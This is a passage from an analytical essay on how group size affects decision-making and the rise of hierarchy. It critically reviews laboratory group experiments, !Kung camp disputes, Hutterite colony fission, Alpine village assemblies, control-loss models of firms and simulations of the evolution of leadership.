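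Groups produced better solutions than a randomly chosen individual but slightly worse ones than the individual with the best earlier score. Their relative efficiency, defined as score divided by time, depended on the complexity of the task. Groups were less efficient than the selected individuals on the simplest tasks, but more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on the most complex. Groups always spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution and then agreeing to submit one. This extra time stayed roughly constant as the task became harder, while the time saved in finding a good solution grew. Groups failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals.

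Efficiency here is measured in elapsed time rather than total hours of labour, so a manager who had other work for two of the three people might still prefer to give the task to one person. The experiment also used only groups of three, so it can't show what happens in groups of six or ten.

*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same kind of task, found the opposite pattern. Students worked alone or in threes over video calls. Groups averaged 100 percent of the maximum score on easy tasks and 90 percent on hard ones, while individuals averaged 94 percent on both. The difference on hard tasks narrowly missed statistical significance. One member shared a screen for the whole group, so the three could not easily work in parallel as Almaatouq's groups could. The study had 85 participants but only seven groups at each level of difficulty, and the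 analysis counted the three members of each group as separate observations. I would give more weight to Almaatouq's larger experiment, though the tools a group uses can affect whether extra people help.

A group's ability to recognise a good answer matters too. In *The more the merrier?*, about 18 percent of participants solved each of two hard puzzles. Among those who failed, 88 percent accepted a correct solution to one puzzle when shown it, but only 36 percent did so for the other. If one member of a group found the correct solution and the group voted on it, with everyone who could solve the puzzle in favour, about 90 percent of people would support it for the first puzzle but only about 47 percent for the second. Adding members makes it more likely that somebody finds the answer to either puzzle, but for the second, a larger group is also more likely to vote that answer down.

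Having to agree can make a group perform worse even when each member understands the problem. Nautilus reports an experiment in which ants and people had to manoeuvre a large T-shaped object through a divided space. The ants did better in groups, while the people did better alone. Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, explained that people had different ideas about which moves to make and often settled for bad solutions. Gates, Suchow and Griffiths (2021), in *Memory transmission in small groups and large networks*, note that people also often recall less in a group than they would alone, and cite a model in which this loss grows as group size increases from one to four.

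Small groups can discuss a question separately and then combine their answers, which gives the benefits of discussion without a large meeting. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment with a live audience in which groups of five discussed their estimates. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that later studies in chatrooms replicated the finding. The groups resemble the lower level of a sequential hierarchy, with averaging in place of the upper level. Averaging works for estimating a number, but there is no obvious way to average two proposals about where to move a camp.

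### From the laboratory to the village

Most of these groups consisted of strangers who spent less than an hour together and wanted the same result. This helps the experiments separate communication problems from conflicts of interest, though willingness to help can still vary. Stefanelli, Imbimbo and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Intelligence Heuristic*, found that 216 students in an anonymous online setting cooperated less in larger groups and on easier tasks. Neighbours who expect to meet again have reasons to cooperate that anonymous students lack.

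Time together changes groups in other ways. In *Forming Groups in a Large-Enrollment Biology Class*, students stayed in the same groups of three or six for a whole term. The groups of six did better on group exams, perhaps partly because they were more likely to include a very strong student, but the researchers concluded that keeping groups together mattered more than their size. In Leavitt's experiment, enjoyment seemed to rise over the 15 trials in the circle and fall in the wheel. The differences were not statistically significant, but if they are real, an arrangement that works well for 50 minutes might cause resentment over several years.

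Familiarity could raise the threshold in a village, where people already know whose judgement to trust and who usually speaks first, though old quarrels could lower it. Villagers can also postpone a decision or move away, whereas a laboratory group must finish the task with the members it has. The experiments therefore support a limit of six people less strongly than they support the claims that agreement takes time and that the pattern of communication affects who leads.

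## What camps, villages and colonies show

To test his theory outside the laboratory, Johnson turned to the !Kung, using the anthropologist Richard Lee's reports of how often they quarrelled.

### Disputes among the !Kung

Lee reported three or four serious disputes a year at camps such as Dobe and Mahopa, which held 40 to 60 people. At /Xai/xai, with 100 to 150 people, there was about one a fortnight, or 26 a year. The larger camp therefore had between 6.5 and 8.67 times as many disputes, and Johnson used the average, 7.59. It had 2.5 times as many people, so disputes per person were about three times as common.

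He then asked which basal unit best explained this ratio. Extended families averaged 11.43 people, so a camp of 40 would contain about 3.5 families and a camp of 100 about 8.7. The pair formula gives 4.4 pairs of families for the smaller camp and 33.5 for the larger, a ratio of 7.61. Johnson repeated the calculation for camps of 60 and 150, got a ratio of 7.27, and averaged the two ratios.

| Unit counted | Pairs in a camp of 40 | Pairs in a camp of 100 | Predicted ratio (average) |
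|---|---|---|---|
| Extended families | 4.4 | 33.5 | 7.44 |
| Nuclear families | 62.6 | 411.7 | 6.56 |
| Adults (71% of people) | 389.1 | 2,485 | 6.37 |
| All individuals | 780 | 4,950 | 6.33 |

Counting extended families comes within 2 percent of the observed average, while counting individuals misses by 17 percent. Johnson concluded that extended families were the units that mattered in large camps. But the arithmetic makes the close match less impressive. If one camp has n units and another has 2.5 times as many, the ratio of their pairs is

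6.25 + 3.75 / (n − 1)

The first term is 2.5 squared, so every possible unit gives at least 6.25. The second term is large only when n is small, which is why extended families give the highest value. Any other division of a camp of 40 into three or four parts, such as circles of friends, would fit equally well.

The dispute counts are also too rough to show which row of the table fits best. One extra dispute a year at the smaller camps would lower the observed ratio from 8.67 to 6.5, a bigger change than the difference between any two rows. The counts are evidence against a simple proportional rule, which would give the larger camp only 2.5 times as many disputes, but they come from very few camps.

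Disputes can rise roughly in proportion to the number of pairs without anyone being overloaded. Suppose any two people have the same small chance of falling out in a given year, however many others are in the camp. A camp of 50 has 1,225 pairs and a camp of 125 has 7,750, so the larger one would have about 6.3 times as many disputes even if everybody could easily keep track of everybody else. Lee's figures are close to this, at roughly one dispute a year for every 350 pairs in the smaller camps and every 300 in the larger. Evidence about decisions, such as how long camps of different sizes took to agree on when to move, would be a better test of Johnson's theory.

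### Agreement in stages

Johnson had a second reason to think that the !Kung changed their basal unit as their camps grew. The anthropologist John Yellen had counted the people in 24 rainy-season camps and two larger dry-season ones. The rainy-season camps averaged 15 people in about three nuclear families, and none had more than six families. The dry-season camps averaged 40 people in three or four extended families, each made up of about three nuclear families living in neighbouring huts. The dry-season camps had more than twice as many people on average, but the average number of units was still between three and four.

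Johnson also estimated when each arrangement would come under strain. At its average size, /Xai/xai would have about 11 extended families and 54 pairs of families, and he treated that number of pairs as the mark of high stress. A camp would reach that many pairs at about 15 people if every adult were a separate party, and at about 40 if each nuclear family were. These are close to the sizes of camp in which the !Kung grouped themselves into nuclear and extended families. However, the benchmark comes from a single camp, and people have families for reasons unrelated to camp decisions. Johnson thought it very unlikely that scalar stress alone explained social organisation, and he cited research linking the size of households to their need for labour and the way they held land.

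In a sequential hierarchy, the adults of a nuclear family would first agree with each other, then with the other nuclear families in their extended family, and finally with the other extended families. Nobody would need to agree with more than a few parties at once. This is Johnson's reconstruction, not something Lee or Yellen observed. Johnson admitted that he didn't know how the process worked, but suggested that fieldworkers could look for it by recording whether people dealt mostly with close kin and whether disputes were more common between distant relatives than between close ones.

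The same pattern might allow much larger groups if the units were clans. Johnson compared 12 peoples of highland New Guinea, whose clans averaged 242 members and whose largest political units averaged 875. Among the Maring, a clan had about 40 people and the largest political unit about 200, or five clans. Among the Chimbu, a clan had 650 people and the largest unit 2,400, or 3.7 clans. Across the 12 peoples, the largest units averaged 4.22 clans and ranged from 1.24 to 7.5. Clan size varied about 17-fold, but the number of clans per unit varied only sixfold.

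These figures fit a limit on the number of parties much better than a limit on population. But they don't show that each clan took part in decisions as one party, or how its 242 members agreed among themselves. If each unit contained about four smaller ones, a clan of that size would need about four levels, and each extra level would slow agreement. The New Guinea peoples also had "big-men", leaders whose influence was usually temporary, so they were not purely egalitarian. Johnson thought their frequent warfare and unstable alliances suggested that these groups were close to the limit of what a sequential hierarchy could hold together in settled communities. He expected the limit to be higher where food supplies were predictable, because people would face fewer difficult decisions.

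In lowland South America, Yanomami villages split when they grew beyond about 200 people, whereas Kayapó villages reached 600 to 800, according to *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* (Alberti, 2014). The anthropologist Robert Carneiro attributed the difference to the Kayapó's nested social groups, which reduced how much information any one group had to handle. The two peoples may differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it is evidence against a fixed population limit for villages without a state.

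### Ritual and feasting

Some farming villages in central Brazil were larger still, with up to 1,400 people. The villagers gathered there for the rainy season but spent most of the year in small nomadic groups. Johnson describes the villages as politically egalitarian but socially elaborate, with age groups, formal friendships and men's societies. According to Daniel Gross, an anthropologist Johnson cites, preparations for one ceremony often began as soon as another had ended. Ceremonies declined when villages lost much of their population, and the small foraging groups had little of this organisation.

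Johnson suggested that ceremonies could relieve scalar stress in several ways besides fixing in advance who does what. Dress and ornament can show which group a person belongs to, so others don't have to ask. A ceremony can bring together an association, such as a men's society, that also has practical work to do. It can also reduce the number of people who must coordinate their work. The !Kung believed that curing ceremonies were more effective with more participants, and when they gathered for one, a smaller group was left to find food for everyone.

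Ceremony and population could also be linked for other reasons. People may gather partly to hold ceremonies, and a big festival needs many participants. Johnson warned that more ritual might be a sign of a society in trouble, although archaeologists often read it as a sign of success. If he was right that ritual is a response to stress, villages with smaller basal units should need it at lower populations.

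Johnson found some support for his theory in prehistoric Europe. Bylany, an early farming settlement in what is now the Czech Republic, had an average of about 17 nuclear families grouped into seven extended families. Villages of similar population in southeastern Europe seem to have had separate houses for nuclear families. Seventeen nuclear families form 136 pairs, while seven extended families form only 21, so Johnson's theory predicts more ritual in the southeastern villages. Archaeologists have found many figurines there but little sign of ceremony at settlements like Bylany. But house size is only indirect evidence of who made decisions together, and people may have used the figurines privately.

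Changes over time in one region are more informative. Bandy (2004), in *Fissioning, Scalar Stress, and Social Evolution in Early Village Societies*, concluded that villages near Lake Titicaca in Bolivia split during the Early Formative period and stopped splitting in the next period, when a regional religious tradition emerged. In Dunbar's account, villages averaged about 127 people around 1500 BC and split at about 170. By 1000 BC the average was about 275, and up to a quarter of the villages had more than 400 people. The new tradition, with its sunken ceremonial courts and decorated serving bowls, appeared shortly afterwards.

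If villages had already doubled in size before the tradition appeared, it may have helped large villages last rather than making them possible in the first place. Splitting may also have become harder for other reasons. Alberti notes Bandy's point that high population density, conflict with outsiders and investment in things people can't carry away all discourage a group from splitting.

### Violence and the move to villages

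In a 2022 comparison of 25 small-scale societies, Dunbar used the share of deaths due to violence as a measure of social stress and found that homicide rises with group size among hunter-gatherers. In hunter-gatherer groups of around 50, violence caused about half of all adult deaths. If the trend continued, everyone in a group of more than 134 would die violently. Dunbar concluded that about 50 people was the most who could live together for long without formal ways to manage conflict.

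That conclusion is a strong one to draw from 11 hunter-gatherer societies. Many of the homicide figures include killings by outsiders, which may have little to do with stress inside a camp. Dunbar argued that most killings in such societies happen within the community, and he found a similar pattern in data that separated the two kinds of killing, but those data covered only seven societies. The comparison is also between different peoples, so it doesn't show what would happen if one people's camps grew. The !Kung camp at /Xai/xai was more than twice the supposed limit and had a serious dispute about every two weeks, which is far short of violence causing most deaths.

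Dunbar fitted a curve with two peaks, at groups of about 40 and 190, to the data for the 14 societies of settled cultivators. He interpreted the peaks as points at which villages had to find new ways to control violence before they could grow further. A curve with six adjustable numbers can fit 14 points quite closely, so the exact positions of the peaks mean little. The lack of a steady rise among the cultivators is more informative.

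Dunbar also recorded whether each society had any of ten institutions that might reduce tension. Men's clubs and community-bonding activities, such as feasts and dances, were uncommon in the smallest villages and more common in those with over 50 people. Recognised leaders and obligations between families linked by marriage were also more common in larger villages, but the increase was more gradual. Each size class of villages contained only four to six societies, so one society could change the percentage with a given institution by 17 to 25 points.

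*Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* extends the sequence, placing the beginnings of more formal religion at roughly 400 people. Salali, Whitehouse and Hochberg (2015), in *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, describe a related theory in which small groups, whose members know each other personally, bond through rare and intense experiences such as painful initiations. Large groups rely on frequent, routine rituals and standard teachings, which can unite people who have never met. Salali and colleagues' simulation models land, growth and war, so it does not test this theory.

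Dunbar emphasises that ritual bonds people, which helps with conflict, while Johnson emphasises that it reduces the communication load. A village could need ritual for either purpose or both, and the remains of a feast would look the same in each case.

Early villages outgrew these sizes fairly quickly. By estimates Dunbar cites, the first settled communities in the Levant had around 60 to 100 people. Typical settlements then grew to about 330 people, then 765, and eventually 3,000 or 4,000, all within about three thousand years. The Tripolye mega-sites of prehistoric Ukraine were larger still.

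### How Hutterite colonies divide

The Hutterites, a Christian group who farm in North America and own property in common, provide much better numbers. Their colonies divide when they become too large. Cherie Olsen collected records of these divisions from 1878 to 1970, and Alberti used them to estimate the size at which scalar stress becomes critical.

His method, logistic regression, finds the curve that best separates two kinds of case. Here the cases were colonies at the point of dividing, which Alberti treated as critically stressed, and colonies just after dividing, which he treated as not critically stressed. The fitted curve gives the probability of critical stress in a colony of n people as

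p = 1 / (1 + e^(18.636 − 0.147n))

The probability reaches 50 percent at 127 people (95 percent interval: 122 to 132) and 99 percent at 158. The model classifies about 98 percent of the cases correctly.

This success is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the threshold of 127 is little more than the midpoint between the average sizes of colonies before and after a split. In the table that Alberti used, 96 colonies averaged 167 people when they divided, and 201 colonies averaged 84 just afterwards, which puts the midpoint at about 125. If colonies had always divided at 300 into two equal halves, the same method would have put critical stress at around 225, whatever the reason for dividing.

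The records also leave out the most useful cases, such as a colony of 140 people that stayed together happily for several years. To estimate how size affects the risk of a split, researchers would need to follow colonies year by year, including the years without a split. The narrow interval measures only how precisely the method can place a line between the two sets of colonies.

The sizes at which colonies divided are more informative. They ranged from 104 to 251, so there was no single breaking point. Hutterites also divide deliberately. According to Dunbar, they try to stay below about 150 because they think larger communities need laws and police, while smaller ones can rely on discussion and peer pressure. Their practice is good evidence of what they have come to believe about size, but weaker evidence of a limit for people in general, because the 96 colonies belonged to two branches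 of one religious tradition and shared its ideas about when to divide. A new colony also needs land and buildings, so the timing may depend partly on money.

Alberti tried to connect the colonies to Johnson's figure of six by estimating the number of married men, who vote on colony policy. He reported about 16 men at the time of a split and 8 afterwards, but his average family size of 8.16 people implies about 20 and 10. Either way, he divided the population by a constant, so the number of men had to halve when the population did. According to *Protocol*, the published plan for a study of influenza among Hutterites, a Canadian colony has about 90 to 100 people in 8 to 12 families, so an ordinary colony has more voting men than Johnson's six. It also has an elected council of five to seven men, whose decisions go to the full meeting for approval. This arrangement fits Johnson's theory better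 than the estimated number of men does.

Alberti tested his model on 29 estimates of village size, most of them for villages with communal buildings or a history of splitting. The most convincing case is Jiangzhai, a Neolithic village in China. Its people built five large communal buildings in the middle phase, when the population was about 255, but none in the earlier phase, when it was about 105, or the later phase, when it was about 71. However, four other villages with only 75 to 100 people also had communal buildings. Alberti attributed these exceptions to poor population estimates. None of the 29 estimates falls between 105 and 150, so the test can't distinguish a threshold of 127 from one of 110 or 145.

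### Six centuries of Alpine assemblies

*Group size in social-ecological systems* (Casari and Tagliapietra, 2018) uses a longer record, from villages in Trentino in the Italian Alps that shared forests and pastures. It draws on 248 lists of who attended village assemblies in 156 communities between 1249 and 1801. Each household sent one representative, usually the father. To estimate each community's population, the researchers adjusted the number present for likely absences and multiplied it by 4.5, their estimate of the average household size. An assembly of 27 men, for example, would usually represent about 32 households and 142 people.

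*A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, the two researchers' summary in Atlas of Science, gives a median group size of 140 and a mean of 176. The average stayed about the same over the centuries, although the region's population more than doubled. Groups that grew too large split into separate communities. Communities rich in forest were about the same size as those rich in pasture, so the type of land does not seem to have determined the limit.

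Among communities recorded more than once, 73 percent of the smallest stayed the same size or grew by the next record, compared with 34 percent of the largest. Communities below about 150 people tended to grow, and those above it tended to shrink. Some of this would happen even if groups had no preferred size. An unusually full assembly makes a community look large, and attendance at the next meeting will probably be closer to normal even if nobody has left. The stable average is stronger evidence, although 100 of the 156 communities appear only once, so the comparison is partly between different villages in different centuries.

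The match with Dunbar's number depends on the assumed size of a household. If households averaged 3.5 people instead of 4.5, the turning point would fall from 150 to 117, and at 5.5 it would rise to 183. About 33 household heads would represent a community of 150, making 528 pairs in the assembly, compared with 15 in a group of six. But the men were following written rules and did not have to settle every question afresh. Meetings could still be a burden. In a 1480 charter, the community of Arco complained about the harm of repeatedly gathering everyone for no good result.

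In Casari and Tagliapietra's simple model of why groups divide, an organised group has a fixed cost F plus a cost that grows faster than its membership, such as n² for n members. Two half-sized groups have twice the fixed cost, but their other costs total only n²/2. Dividing therefore lowers the total cost when n is greater than the square root of 2F. The best size in this model depends on the cost of running a separate organisation, so it need not be 150 everywhere.

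Evidence from other shared resources also varies. In 84 cases from around the world, mostly fisheries and irrigation systems, the researchers found a median of 109 users but a mean of 235, which implies that some groups were very large. Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, found that group size had a nonlinear effect on shared forests. According to Casari and Tagliapietra, that study found that groups of eight or nine households, or about 30 people, managed their forests best.

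Differences among members may matter as well as their number. Casari and Tagliapietra used the variety of surnames in an assembly to estimate how varied its families' interests were. Communities with more varied surnames had more official roles and longer written charters. Surnames are a crude measure, but the result suggests that some of the Alpine rules dealt with conflicting interests rather than the difficulty of talking to many people.

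### What people gain from larger settlements

Size can also benefit a group. Johnson cites Yellen's finding that larger !Kung camps tended to stay in place longer than smaller ones, which Yellen attributed to the advantages of scale. Smith (2019), in *Energized Crowding and the Generative Role of Settlement Aggregation and Urbanization*, argues that having more people in close contact causes scalar stress but also helps them learn from each other, build trust and share facilities such as markets and temples.

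Smith's evidence comes from settlement scaling research, which compares the settlements of one region to see how their features change with population. The basic equation is

Y = a × N^β

where Y is a total such as wealth, N is population and a is a constant. If β is 1, a settlement with twice as many people has twice as much wealth. If β is greater than 1, wealth per person is higher in larger settlements. The theory predicts a β of 7/6, or about 1.17, for wealth. At that value, doubling the population multiplies total wealth by 2.25, so each person has about 12 percent more.

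The physicist Luis Bettencourt derived this prediction from a settlement's population, how far people can travel, how likely they are to meet and how much they produce on average. He developed the model for modern cities, where studies have found values from 1.10 to 1.22. The values for two groups of prehistoric North American villages were similar, at 1.17 in the Mesa Verde region and 1.19 in the Middle Missouri region. The model also predicts a β of about 0.67 for the land a settlement occupies, and the values for these villages were 0.66 and 0.67. Larger villages were therefore more crowded and also richer per person.

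These comparisons don't show that a particular village became richer as it grew. Prosperous places may attract more people, and villages that handled crowding badly may have broken up before they grew large. Some of the studies of ancient settlements estimate wealth from building size, but a large house might reflect what a powerful family took from others. Crime also rises faster than population in modern cities, so the harms of contact can grow along with the benefits.

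When a settlement grows from 100 to 1,000 people, the number of possible pairs increases about a hundredfold, while a β of 1.17 implies only a 15-fold increase in total wealth. If scalar stress rose in proportion to the number of pairs, it would soon outgrow the benefits. Settlements of several thousand people lasted, so their residents must have avoided most of that stress.

Neighbourhoods may be one way they did so. Smith reports that cities of every period have had them, whether or not the authorities planned them, and thinks the most likely reason is that a person can deal with only so many people. A neighbourhood can reduce the number of people its residents meet regularly without giving them any part in the city's decisions. Settlement scaling can therefore show that people benefit from living near each other, but not that they act on shared decisions.

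## Models of why hierarchy helps and what it costs

Archaeologists, economists and biologists have built models of how a chain of command helps large groups, what disadvantages it has, and why people would accept orders.

### Fewer links between people

A simultaneous hierarchy of n members needs only n − 1 links, however many levels it has, because everyone except the person at the top has one direct superior.

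Johnson's formula S × C^L gives the number of people such a hierarchy could hold. Suppose the basal unit (S) is a village of 150 people, the span of control (C) is six and there are four levels of control (L). One ruler directs 6 governors, who direct 36 district heads, who direct 216 local officials, who each look after six villages. The hierarchy then holds 6⁴ = 1,296 villages, or 194,400 people. It needs 1,554 links to connect the villages and the 259 officials, whereas linking every pair of villages directly would take 839,160.

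Although the hierarchy has few links, a message between villages under different governors has to travel along eight of them. If one official stops passing messages on, everyone below that official loses contact with the rest. Someone also has to check whether one village's plans conflict with another's, and counting links doesn't measure that work.

Johnson had included this work in an earlier model, a chapter in *Social Archeology*, edited by Redman, Berman and colleagues (1978). Without a coordinator, n units have n(n − 1)/2 channels to monitor and the same number of relationships to settle, which makes n(n − 1) pieces of work. With a coordinator they need only n channels. But the coordinator still has to settle all n(n − 1)/2 relationships and also deal with each of the n units. The saving is

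n(n − 1) − [n(n − 1)/2 + 2n] = n(n − 5)/2

A coordinator saves nothing with five units and first saves work with six, when the total falls from 30 to 27.

This apparent independent support for the laboratory threshold of six depends on Johnson's assumption that every piece of work is equally demanding, which he made because he had no way to compare them. If dealing with the coordinator took twice as much effort as the other work, a coordinator would first save work with ten units. If it took half as much, a coordinator would do so with four.

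In this model, a single leader takes over the pair problem without removing it, but dividing the units into groups makes it smaller. If two coordinators look after three units each, they settle six relationships within their groups and one between themselves, and the total falls from 27 to 20. Nobody considers the nine relationships between units in different groups, so a hierarchy should work best when units under different superiors rarely affect each other.

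### Spans of control in real organisations

Johnson collected measurements of how many subordinates superiors have. The chief executives of 52 organisations around Birmingham in England, including car makers, chocolate makers and city departments, had an average of 6.08 subordinates. In the United States, 53 state and territorial employment agencies had an average of 6.6 major subdivisions. In 1938, eight subchiefs in Basutoland (now Lesotho) had an average of 5.13 local communities under them.

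The averages are similar even though the Birmingham organisations ranged from 251 to 16,500 employees. But individual spans vary widely, from 2 to 14 in Birmingham and from 2 to 13 in the American agencies, and they varied even more in late imperial China. The standard deviation in Birmingham was about 3. Changing every span in the example above from six to three would reduce the hierarchy to 12,150 people, and changing every span to nine would increase it to 984,150. The formula shows how quickly capacity grows with each level, but it is not useful for predicting the population of a real state.

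Part of the variation depends on the task. Johnson cites research showing that spans are narrower when the work is more complex or a unit has more responsibilities. He also expected spans to narrow as rulers tried to control subordinates more closely. So a span of six may be typical only of moderately difficult work. His 1978 model predicted an average of 3.66. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* tries to explain a ratio of between 3 and 4 from one level to the next, which its introduction describes as common in human and animal hierarchies.

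Johnson also noticed that larger societies have fewer kinds of official per thousand people. With a fixed span of six, there is about one official for every five basal units, however many levels there are. He inferred that the basal units must get bigger as societies grow, for example from families to clans or clusters of villages. The idea is plausible, but the correlation he reported, −0.96, is weak evidence for it. He divided the number of kinds of official by population and then correlated the result with population, which tends to produce a strong negative correlation whenever the number of kinds grows slowly. Another weakness is that the data count kinds of official, not how many people held each post.

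### What gets lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss limits how large a firm can profitably become. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his reasoning in detail. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it in turn.

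Williamson used α for the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every step down the hierarchy, the share that reaches the bottom of an organisation with n levels is α^(n−1). An organisation with six levels has five steps, so when α is 0.9, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

Fewer levels would mean fewer losses, but each manager would then have more subordinates and less time for each. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and 90 percent of an instruction's content survives each step down the hierarchy. With a span of ten, instructions take two steps from top to bottom, and 81 percent survives. With a span of five, they take three steps, and 73 percent survives. But if managers with fewer subordinates gave each one enough extra attention to raise the share surviving each step above about 93 percent, the taller firm would do better.

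These losses limit firm size because they compound with each added level. With a span of six, adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by six, but if α is 0.9, it multiplies useful output by only 5.4. Output per worker falls by a tenth with each added level while wages do not fall, and managers at the new top level are paid more than those below, so adding a level eventually reduces profit.

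Williamson pointed out that control loss occurs even if subordinates share their superiors' aims, and gets worse if they don't. It is therefore partly a communication problem. Some of the loss comes from limited attention rather than garbled messages. As a firm expands, its chief executive cannot absorb the new information and keep all the old, and so has to give up detail.

The assumption that losses simply accumulate is questionable. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that monitoring could limit errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. But a manager can ask what an instruction meant if it makes no sense, or compare two reports of the same event, and either would stop an error from travelling further. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* uses a network model to show that ties between people at the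 same level can also limit control loss. (Henri Fayol was a French writer on management.) Written instructions can help too.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make the much stronger claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a superior with poor information asks the wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and then knows even less. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decision rounds each. But the collapse depends on their assumption that the quality of answers deteriorates faster than the quality of questions. An earlier version in which the two deteriorated in proportion produced no collapse. They considered that version unrealistic, citing experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. They acknowledge that the model doesn't prove anything.

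Losses of control in real firms have some limits. Canbäck, whose 2002 doctoral thesis examined the limits of firm size, wrote that no American business had more than ten levels at the time of his research. A ten-level firm with 90 percent control at each step would carry out only 39 percent of its leader's intentions. Large firms may lose much less than 10 percent at each step, or their leaders may delegate so much that detailed instructions matter little.

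### Delay, and sending only the hard problems upward

Hierarchies also take time to reach decisions. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity and judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

Suppose, for example, that 64 local reports arrive at once, each with one number to be added up, and that a person can read a number and add it to a running total in one minute. One person needs 64 minutes. Eight people can each add up eight reports in 8 minutes. They then combine their totals in pairs, going from eight totals to four, then two, then one, which takes 3 more minutes, so the answer is ready after 11 minutes. Sixteen people need 8 minutes and 32 need 7. Doubling the staff soon saves very little because some steps have to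 wait for others.

Adding numbers suits a hierarchy unusually well, because partial totals lose nothing that the final total needs. But a one-line summary of a dispute between two villages may leave out what the superior has to know, and the superior may have to send questions back down.

Delay does more harm when conditions change quickly. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, found that larger organisations gain by pooling risks and by sharing information and costs, but that the time spent processing information makes them rely on older information. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, concluded that in a large enough hierarchy the top office costs more to run than its work is worth. A hierarchy can grow larger if lower offices make some of the decisions, while a faster-changing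 environment favours smaller hierarchies.

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano 2000) models a hierarchy in which most information never goes up. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a superior, who can solve rarer ones and sends any that remain unsolved to the next level. The few people at the top deal only with the most unusual problems.

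In this arrangement, the span of control depends on how much the workers know. If each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of them, and each question takes a tenth of a superior's day, the superior can support 1/(0.2 × 0.1), or 50, workers. If the workers could solve 90 percent, the superior could support 100. That fits the finding that routine work allows wider spans. Faster communication also widens the span, because asking for help takes less time, but it gives workers less reason to learn the answers themselves. The model assumes that workers recognise which problems they can't solve, since a worker who is confident in a wrong answer won't send the problem upward.

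### How leaders could arise

These economic models assume a hierarchy already exists, but in a model by the sociologists Mayhew and Levinger (1976), one can arise by chance. As Johnson describes it, people interact at random but can process only a limited amount of information, and the probability that a few of them dominate the interaction rises with group size. With the most likely values, unequal control starts at about seven people.

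Chance alone easily produces unequal participation. If six remarks fall at random among three people, each person makes exactly two about 12 percent of the time. With six people, each makes exactly one about 1.5 percent of the time. But a person who happens to talk most in one meeting may talk least in the next. An accidental difference becomes lasting leadership only if something else reinforces it, such as deference to whoever led last time.

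Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, asked whether leaders could evolve because they help a group to agree faster. In their simulation, each person has an opinion x between 0 and 1 and an influence α. At each step one person speaks to 30 randomly chosen listeners. A person's chance of being the speaker rises with the fourth power of α, so a leader with an α of 0.75 is 81 times as likely to speak as any one follower with an α of 0.25. Each listener v then moves towards the speaker u:

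new xᵥ = xᵥ + (αᵤ − αᵥ)(xᵤ − xᵥ)

If the difference in influence is below 0.01, the simulation uses 0.01 instead. The discussion ends when the standard deviation of opinions falls below 0.05. Larger groups took longer to reach consensus, but the increase was much smaller when they had a few leaders.

Part of this result follows from the equation. A leader with an opinion of 0.8 moves a follower from 0.2 to 0.5 in one conversation. A speaker with the same opinion but only as much influence as the listener moves the listener to just 0.206. In the model, equals therefore persuade each other fifty times more slowly than a leader persuades a follower, whatever the merits of their arguments. Real people who respect each other's judgement may change their minds much more quickly, which would make the advantage of having leaders smaller.

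Perret and colleagues next let influence pass from parents to children, with occasional random changes, in 50 groups linked by migration. Each group had to agree on how to carry out a shared task. Larger groups produced more, at first with increasing returns, but time spent reaching agreement left less to share. People whose initial opinion was close to the final decision got a larger share, and those with more resources had more children.

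Over the model's 10,000 generations, most people evolved low influence and a few evolved high influence, while groups grew from about 50 to several hundred. Followers received less than their leaders but more than they would have in a leaderless group. Larger groups gained more from leadership, which in turn allowed them to grow. Similarly, in an earlier model by Powers and Lehmann, groups with leaders grew to about twice the size of egalitarian ones, and followers were better off even when leaders took a large part of the surplus, according to Archaeology (2014).

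Hierarchy did not evolve when a speaker could reach many listeners at once or when decisions were not urgent. It also broke down when leaders could take too much, because everyone then did better by trying to lead. In the standard version, the largest possible share was only twice the smallest, so the model could explain leaders with modest privileges but not kings.

It also leaves out whether leaders make good decisions. Powers, Perret and Currie (2023), in *Playing the political game*, addressed part of this by having groups decide how much of their common product to spend on punishing people who don't contribute. When hierarchy could evolve, groups averaged 147 people and 91 percent cooperation. When everyone had the same fixed influence, the averages fell to 28 people and 14 percent. The equal groups again had a built-in handicap, because their members moved each other's opinions by only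 1 percent at a time.

When Powers and colleagues required very close agreement, however, leaders did not solve the problem. Long discussions brought the rules closer to what a few leaders wanted, and followers' preferences had little effect. Groups then often spent too little on punishment, and cooperation collapsed. This drawback of hierarchy is different from control loss, because the group faithfully carries out a bad decision by its leaders.

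Competing leaders can also slow agreement by pulling followers in different directions. Perret and colleagues found that when leaders were much more influential than followers, groups with a single leader coped best with growth. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) considers whether this advantage could explain why societies set up formal offices, which take more resources than informal leadership but let people choose one leader deliberately.

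### Coercion and control of resources

The rival explanation is that hierarchy exists because some people can force others to obey, or because they control the land and stored food that others need. Perret and colleagues argue that this cannot explain how hierarchy began, because before there were armies and taxes, a would-be ruler faced coalitions of followers with throwing weapons. But force doesn't always require a state. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast as one reason not to assume that foragers were generally egalitarian.

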